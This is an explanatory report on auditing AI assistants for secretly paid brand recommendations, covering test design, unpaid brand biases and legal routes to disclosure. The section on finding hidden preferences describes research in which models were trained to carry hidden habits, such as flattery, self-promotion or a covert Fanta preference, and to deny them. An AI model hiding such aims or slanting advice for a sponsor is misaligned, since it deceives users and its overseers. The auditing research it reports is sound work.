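Each question needs several runs, because any single answer is partly random. The runs should alternate between conditions tested over the same period, such as two tiers, so that an update affects both. Whoever scores the answers shouldn't know which condition they came from, and should count naming a brand separately from recommending it. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, found that language models name Nike when asked for a running-shoe brand but recommend Brooks when asked for a recommendation. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) offers a measure of recommendations, Brand Recommendation Probability, which uses repeated answers.

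Most auditors will need software to score the answers, and it can fail without warning. *Just Ask for a Table* first repeated Wu and colleagues' flight test with a limit of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) for each verdict from the judging model. One judge used all 64 on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. The measured sponsored rate was 4.7%, compared with the about 65% expected from the original study. Auditors who keep every full answer can score them again after finding such a mistake.

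### How many answers the test needs

Suppose Alder appears in half of the answers before the deal. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise, testing at the 5% level, the auditor needs this many independent answers in each condition:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true rates before and after. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% takes about 385 answers per condition. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% takes about 1,560, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number. For a lesser-known chain whose rate doubled from 5% to 10%, it would take about 430.

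Software can collect that many answers cheaply, but making them independent is harder. In *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) ran about 12,000 queries on OpenAI and Anthropic models with web search. They compared the recommended brands using Jaccard similarity, which is 1 for identical lists. Two answers to the same question scored 0.50 to 0.61 on average. Answers to questions that differed only in wording, such as "best CRM" and "top CRM" (software for managing customers), scored 0.29. Adding a detail such as a country lowered the score to about 0.14.

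The researchers work for a company called Unusual and used only about 20 basic questions for the rewording test, but the gap is too large to dismiss. A thousand answers to "What is the best hotel chain?" may be a poor guide to the answers for "Which hotel chain should I use?", because they all share whatever is peculiar to the first wording.

The auditor therefore has to plan the number of questions as well as the number of answers. Suppose the deal raises Alder's rate by d on average, but by more for some questions than for others. The auditor needs about

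k = 7.84 × (τ² + w/m) / d²

questions, each asked m times in both conditions. τ is the standard deviation of the deal's true effect across questions, and w is the average of p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) for a single question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alder starts at 50% on every question and gains 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Then w is 0.45. The auditor could ask 385 questions once each, or 67 questions ten times each, which makes 670 answers per condition. With fewer than about 32 questions, no number of repeats would be enough.

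How many repeats are worthwhile depends on the questions. In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin (2026) calculated how reliably repeated answers distinguish one question's brand count from another's, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Five runs scored 0.96 across 250 different questions, but only 0.27 across five versions of one question about gifts. Żatuchin recommends a small pilot to decide how many runs to use. The paper's first version gave fixed numbers of runs, but Żatuchin withdrew them because they came from artificial data that the code had substituted for the real answers. Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that sells a product using the method.

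### Brands that models favour for free

Models have strong brand preferences even when nobody seems to have paid for them, so a test for payment has to measure those preferences first. Monaco and colleagues collected 19,200 answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar about sport, fashion and beauty, insurance and travel in Italy. The models mentioned and cited the most popular fifth of brands 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. The average covers only brands that at least one model named at least five times, so the gap between a famous brand and an obscure one must be wider. An assistant naming Alder twice as often as the typical chain would therefore be no reason to suspect a deal.

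Web search didn't reduce this bias. A brand with ten times as many Google searches as another appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred with web search turned off, and in 0.89 more with it on. One reason may be that a model can search for brands it already knows. On travel questions, 45% of the most popular brands that GPT-5.5 mentioned were already in its first search query, before it had seen any web page, compared with 7% of the least popular.

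A brand name alone can determine which product a model recommends. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, offered three models ten products that differed only in brand name, one real and nine invented. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. Monaco and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they changed the names on one of five real product pages. Under an invented brand, the page ranked 0.44 places lower on average. Those five pages also differed in content, so the models had more information than the name. In a paired test, the matched rival must therefore be about as well known as the sponsor.

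Monaco and colleagues also rewrote the page in three styles, two of them from earlier research on GEO, while keeping every fact the same. The page rose by about 0.02 of a place, which could be chance. This suggests that vendors who only restyle pages offer little benefit. The result is weak evidence about the articles in the Chinese network, which added claims and gave the search engine new pages to find.

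Some unpaid preferences benefit the model's maker. Parikh gave 102 models short questions about 42 kinds of product. When asked which AI assistant to use, Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of their answers, while other companies' models did so in 15%. That gap is far larger than most sponsors could expect to buy. It may come from training each model to know its own name and maker, since Google's models recommended Google's search engine and Chrome less often than other companies' models did.

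### Other reasons for a change

Training can also shift a model's preferences between brands without anyone intending it. Parikh followed three open models through direct preference optimisation, a stage in which a model learns which of two answers is better. This stage raised the models' preference for the wider panel's recommended brands over the market leaders by 11 to 24 points. The recommended brands were often specialists such as Brooks. Yet the training data hardly mentioned them. Parikh searched 260,000 pairs of answers for one model and found only three in which the better answer named the recommended brand. The same stage changed one model's choice of sauce from ketchup to pesto, and a pesto company is unlikely to have caused that change.

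These shifts are larger than the 10-point rise in the Alder example. If Alder's rate jumps in the week after a deal, the operator may have released a new model. Comparing Alder with a matched rival helps only partly, because retraining can favour one of two similar brands. Operators can also change the software around a model without changing its name. An auditor can estimate how often such jumps happen by running the same comparison on dates when no deal began. If one in five of those comparisons shows a jump as large as Alder's, Alder's jump is weak evidence that the deal had an effect.

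Comparing the free and paid tiers avoids the problem of dates but has other problems. The free tier may run a cheaper model or search fewer pages, and either could change which hotels appear in its answers. The operator might also favour its sponsors on both tiers, in which case the comparison would not reveal the favouritism.

Qiu and Mei consider it inherently ambiguous whether a slanted answer reflects a commercial interest or the model's own bias, since both work through emphasis and omission. That is right for a single answer. But if answers about several new sponsors changed soon after each deal, and answers about their rivals did not, the pattern would be much harder to explain without commercial influence.

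### Answers that depend on the user

An auditor who uses a new account with no history may miss a deal that affects only certain people. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more often to users who seemed rich. A short description of the buyer changes answers even without a sponsor. Monaco and colleagues began each question with three sentences describing a shopper who wanted to save money. In three of the four sectors, the engines' searches then mentioned price 86 to 96% of the time, compared with 25 to 46% without the description. The answers also drew on different sources and favoured popular brands slightly less.

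Test accounts let an auditor control the user's history. The auditor could ask which hotels to book, using a set of accounts like the one Lurie and colleagues used to audit ChatGPT's ads. To test whether recommendations vary with a user's wealth, the auditor could give pairs of accounts the same history except for the user's job. But an invented history is less detailed than years of real use, and an operator might recognise accounts used only for shopping questions.

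Real users can instead donate their conversations. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, collected similar donations from YouTube users for *Does This Button Work?* (2022), in which 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded the videos YouTube recommended to them. The extension also added a button for rejecting a video, and Mozilla randomly assigned which signal the button sent to YouTube. This allowed it to compare groups of real users without knowing anything about YouTube's software. The most effective signal, "Don't recommend channel", prevented only 43% of unwanted recommendations.

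An extension for AI assistants could work in the same way by adding the request to ignore sponsors to a random half of its volunteers' shopping questions. Without such an experiment, donated conversations are hard to interpret, because a person who was recommended Alder may have asked for something that suited Alder. The auditor could put the donated question to a fresh account, but the answer might change for innocent reasons, such as the original user having mentioned a budget last year. Conversations with an assistant are also more private than a list of videos, so donors may not be typical, and they may hold back the chats about debt or illness where paid advice would do the most harm.

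### Finding a preference inside the model

If an operator has trained its preference for Alder into the model, auditors won't find it in the system prompt. AI safety researchers have tested how well auditors discover such hidden aims, usually by planting one in a model themselves.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden habits and to deny it. The habits ranged from flattery to a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the habit in 35.5% of its attempts. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It gave the model many pieces of raw text to continue outside the usual chat format, which ordinary users of an assistant can't do.

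Tools for reading the model's internal activity raised the agent's average success rate only from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. On the models most strongly trained not to confess, the tools made the agent slightly less successful, partly because it wasted time on false leads. But the agent reliably found one of the habits, subtle self-promotion, just by chatting with the model. Advertising has to appear in the answers to work, so it may be easier to find than an aim that a model rarely acts on.

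Access to training records may help more than access to the model's internals. In an earlier contest that Sheshadri and colleagues mention, four teams of people looked for a model's hidden objective, and three found it. The team that failed was the only one without the model's weights and training data.

Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, gave a small Llama model a preference for Fanta by training it to imitate a version whose system prompt favoured the drink. The training text was about unrelated subjects, so a reader would have found no advertising in it. Two auditing agents that could only chat with the model identified the preference in 33% and 17% of their sessions.

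The researchers then attached a small add-on to the original, unbiased model and trained it to imitate the suspect one. The add-on was too small to copy every difference, so it mostly learned the most consistent one, and the resulting model showed the preference far more readily. The agents' success rates rose to 100% and 67%. On a second model, from the Qwen family, the first agent's rate rose only from 8% to 47%. The method requires the suspect model's exact output probabilities and the model it was made from, which the maker of an assistant has but an outsider testing ChatGPT does not.

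The low detection rates for chat alone may understate how often auditors would catch hidden advertising. The biased Qwen model named Fanta in 82% of its answers about soft drinks, so anyone who asked a few questions on that topic would have become suspicious. The agents' difficulty was thinking to ask about soft drinks. An auditor who looks only for paid recommendations can work through a list of products, and Parikh's 42 categories already include soda. A sponsor could still escape detection by paying for recommendations on a narrower topic, such as hotels near one airport.

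### What inside access adds

An auditor inside the company could avoid most of this guesswork. The system prompt would contain the sentence about Alder, its revision history would show when somebody added it, and the contract would give the price. Conversation logs would show how many people received the recommendation. If the preference came from training, the auditor could check what the company had rewarded.

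The auditor could also rerun saved questions with Alder's sentence deleted and everything else unchanged. This would directly estimate how often the assistant would recommend the hotel if there were no deal, which outsiders can only approximate. The auditor would not need to find a matched rival or allow for model updates.

No single record is enough to show whether a payment influenced the answers. The system prompt may contain nothing that favors Alder because the operator boosts Alder in its search rankings instead, and Qiu and Mei note that outside auditors usually can't see those rankings. The payment may also appear in a contract as a technology partnership. The auditor should start with a list of the companies that pay the operator, then check what each one gets in return, from the search index to the reward records.

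Employees could reveal a deal without any audit, since somebody has to negotiate the contract and somebody else has to edit the system prompt or change the rankings. California law protects employees who report suspected violations of state or federal law to a government agency, and secret paid recommendations could well violate the ban on deceptive practices. But a deal to add a single sentence to a system prompt might involve only a handful of people who would know about it.

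### Who can demand to see it

The FTC has the clearest power in the United States to compel disclosure. It can require documents and testimony from a company under investigation, and it can order companies to answer detailed questions for a general study even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies that offer chatbots as companions, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent, asking among other things how they make money from users' engagement. The FTC could use similar orders to obtain every large chatbot operator's commercial arrangements and past system prompts.

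In the EU, the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines, including Google Search, but only to study risks to society as a whole. A court can also order companies to hand over documents in a lawsuit. A rival hotel chain would have the motive and the money to sue. American judges tend to dismiss cases that rest on suspicion alone, so an outsider's paired test could be most valuable here. The test only needs to persuade a judge to let the rival see the contract, not prove that Alder paid.

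Outside auditors will soon have access to some of the largest AI companies. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though the White House was considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The companies have agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

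These auditors probably won't look for paid recommendations. Their announced job is to monitor the safety of models, and a hotel paying to be recommended is not a safety problem in the usual sense. The companies will also hire their own auditors. The six companies don't include Microsoft and Amazon, which sell ads in their assistants, or the small businesses that run agents' tools.

The auditors might still find a deal by accident. Anyone who checks a company's internal controls is likely to ask who can change the system prompt and whether the company records changes, and that record would include a sentence about Alder. The January standards could make discovery depend less on chance by requiring staff to note the reason for each change and any payment connected with it.
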